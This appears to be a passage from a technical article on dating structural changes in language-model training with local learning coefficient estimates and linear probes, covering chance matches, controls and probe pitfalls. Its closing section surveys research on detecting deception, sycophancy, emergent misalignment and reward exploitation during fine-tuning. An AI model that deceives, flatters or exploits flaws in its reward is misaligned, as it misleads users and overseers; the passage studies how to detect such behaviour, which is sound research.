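An analyst who dates many measurements will find some that match a boundary even if none is related to the LLC. Suppose a date matches a boundary when it is within 10% of it, the same rule as for plateaus in single heads. On a logarithmic scale, the windows around the four boundaries cover 4 · log(1.1/0.9) / log 500, or about 13%, of the range from step 100 to step 50,000.

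If ten unrelated measurements have dates that fall independently and evenly over this range, the chance that at least one matches is

1 − (1 − 0.13)^10 ≈ 75%

The chance of at least three matches is 13%, and the chance of at least four is 3%. Two or three matches out of ten would therefore be weak evidence. If the analyst reports only the matches and not how many measurements they tried, readers cannot assess the evidence.

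Real dates don't spread evenly over a run. If they all fall between the start of the first window and the end of the last, from 810 to 18,700, the windows cover 26% of that range and the chance that at least one of ten dates matches rises to 95%. Using intervals to decide matches also raises the chance. If every date has an interval of 15% either way and counts as a match when the interval touches a window, the chance of a match over the full range is 29% for a single date and 97% for at least one of ten. The matching rule should therefore use the date itself, with the interval reported beside it.

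The remedy is to choose the measurements to be dated, the layer, the probe settings and the window widths before looking at the LLC curve. Naming the expected boundary also helps, because a single measurement has a 13% chance of matching some boundary but only a 3% chance of matching one named in advance.

Repeating the comparison with different training seeds strengthens it further, though less than multiplying the probabilities would suggest. If the dates were random in every run, three matches with a named boundary would have a chance of about 1 in 30,000. But runs with the same data and settings tend to develop on similar schedules, so a measurement that always changes near step 8,500 will match a boundary that always falls near step 8,500, even if the two are unrelated. A better test is whether the change comes later in runs where the boundary comes later. Unrelated dates would fall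 in exactly the same order as the boundaries 1 time in 24 with four seeds, but 1 time in 6 with three, which is too often for the test to be useful. In some of Wang and colleagues' repeat runs, the whole-network estimate never fell, so the analyst also has to decide beforehand how to count a run in which the expected boundary is missing.

Deliberately changing the schedule would be even more convincing. Lee and colleagues sped up the formation of induction heads by upweighting repeated sequences at the right time. If the boundaries on either side of the induction stage moved by a similar amount, shared timing would no longer be a sufficient explanation. No one appears to have tried this with an LLC series.

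### What each combination of results means

Once the pairs and measurements are fixed, the comparison has four possible outcomes. In the table, a change in the LLC means one larger than the variation between sampler seeds, and a change in the probe or feature means one larger than in the controls.

| LLC estimate | Probe or feature | Likely explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | A common cause, or coincidence | Ablation; other seeds |
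| No change | No change | Nothing relevant happened, or changes cancelled | Estimates for single heads |
| Changes | No change | The change lies elsewhere, or the probe was already at its limit | Other layers and properties; reverse prediction |
| No change | Changes | Rotated activations, or a change too small for the whole-network estimate | Retrained probe; estimates for single heads |

When the LLC estimate changes and probe accuracy rises during a stage, the probe shows that a property became easier to read from the network's activations. It doesn't show that the network uses the property, or that this change caused the LLC to change. Ablating the component that carries the property, at both checkpoints, tests whether the network uses it. Testing whether it caused the LLC change is harder, because several structures usually form in one stage and the LLC estimate adds up their effects.

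If neither changes, the pair is probably unsuitable for the question and could serve as another control, unless changes in different heads cancelled out.

A change in the LLC alone is the most common result one should expect, because a probe tests one property and the LLC responds to all of them. (It can also drift without any transition, as it did in the toy model at low sparsity.) But a probe may also miss a change in the very property it tests. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, trained small networks to recover two hidden variables. With 1,024 units, a linear probe recovered the variables perfectly whether or not training had included weight decay. They then reversed the direction of prediction and asked how much of the variation in the activations the two variables could explain:

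R²_rev = 1 − (unexplained variation in the activations) / (total variation in the activations)

This came to 0.99 with weight decay and 0.78 without. The networks organized the variables differently, and the ordinary probe could not detect it.

The same experiment shows that a probe can score high without any training. In networks with random, untrained weights, the probe's score rose with width and was close to perfect at about 100 units, while the reverse score levelled off near 0.2. A linear probe can read almost any smooth property from a wide enough set of random features, so an analyst should train the same probe at step 0 and use its accuracy there as the baseline. Kutluozen and colleagues worked with simulations and vision models. The reverse score is also low when the network encodes a property faithfully along a curve, so a low score doesn't show that the property is missing.

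The remaining case, a change in the probe's accuracy alone, is the most likely to mislead. Suppose that between two checkpoints, training rotates all the network's activations by 90 degrees in some plane and adjusts the later weights to match, so the network's predictions stay the same. A probe trained at the first checkpoint still uses the old direction, where the property no longer appears, and its accuracy falls to chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this as a general problem for probes and autoencoders trained at one checkpoint and used at another.

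The LLC estimate would barely notice such a rotation. Rotating the activations amounts to rotating the weights that write to them and read from them, which changes neither the loss nor the distances between settings of the weights. The sampler with one step size for all weights would therefore face the same surface and the same pull as before. (Some kinds of normalization layer break this symmetry, and a sampler with a separate step size for each weight does not respect it exactly.)

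Feature directions can rotate a lot during training. Ge and colleagues found that most feature directions in Pythia-160M before step 1,000 were nearly orthogonal to the same features' directions afterwards. The directions then turned more slowly, and at the end of training they were still notably similar to those just after step 1,000. Xu and colleagues also saw directions drift well after the features had acquired their final meaning. If one checkpoint came from before step 1,000 in such a model and the other from after, nearly every probe transferred between them would fail, whether or not both checkpoints represented the property.

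Training a fresh probe at the second checkpoint separates the two explanations. If the old probe fails and the new one does as well as the old one used to, the network still encodes the property, but in a different direction. If both fail, the network no longer encodes it in a linearly readable form. The dates and differences described earlier should therefore come from probes retrained at every checkpoint with the same amount of data and the same settings. The accuracy of a transferred probe separately measures how far the activations have turned.

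If the retrained probe also changes while the LLC estimate stays flat, the change may be too local to show up in an estimate for the whole network. The obvious next step is to estimate the LLC for a single head or on data where the property matters.

### Refusal, deception and misalignment after fine-tuning

Much of the interest in comparing checkpoints comes from AI safety. Developers who fine-tune a pretrained model to refuse harmful requests, for example, want to know when that disposition forms and whether a harmful one has formed alongside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* surveys work on forecasting such behavior but gives no example of anyone using LLC boundaries to choose the checkpoints. There seems to be no established result to build on, though the survey may have missed unpublished or very recent attempts.

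The work described here uses signals other than the local learning coefficient (LLC). Researchers can extract directions in activation space that represent character traits, such as sycophancy or malice, from written descriptions of those traits. Shifts in a model's personality during fine-tuning correlate strongly with movement along these directions. Related features predict whether fine-tuning will produce emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly. For reinforcement learning from human feedback, researchers used the reward model's uncertainty, the policy's drift and the diversity of outputs to predict when a model would start to exploit flaws in its reward. Their predictor had an ROC-AUC of 0.82, meaning it ranked a random case of exploitation above a random case without exploitation 82% of the time. An LLC-based marker would have to add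 information beyond such signals, most of which require less computation.

*Automating LLM Auditing with Developmental Interpretability*, a project plan posted on a forum, proposes tracking how sparse-autoencoder features change during fine-tuning and using those changes to audit the model.

The procedure for induction could be applied to refusal and deception in two ways, both untested. One is to take a pretraining checkpoint from each side of a stage boundary, fine-tune both on the same data for the same number of steps, and do the same with a control pair. If refusal generalized differently between the checkpoints on either side of the boundary but not between the control checkpoints, something that formed in that stage would be a plausible cause. Matching the controls on loss is especially important because a more capable model may refuse more accurately, or deceive more successfully,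 just by understanding the request better. The published boundaries come from a language model with three million weights, which is far too small for studying these behaviors, so the work would have to start by estimating the LLC across the checkpoints of a larger model.

The other way is to estimate the LLC during fine-tuning. Refusals make up a small share of ordinary text, so the loss would have to be measured on prompts that call for a refusal. When fine-tuning starts, the model is far from a minimum of the loss on the new data, and the slope makes the estimate much too low. As fine-tuning flattens the slope, the estimate rises even if the shape of the loss surface is otherwise unchanged. At the settings Wang and colleagues used for single heads, a slope that falls from 2 to 0 would raise the estimate by 18. One would need to repeat the estimates with the model's own predictions as the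 target, which removes the slope, before treating any turn in the curve as the point where a disposition formed.
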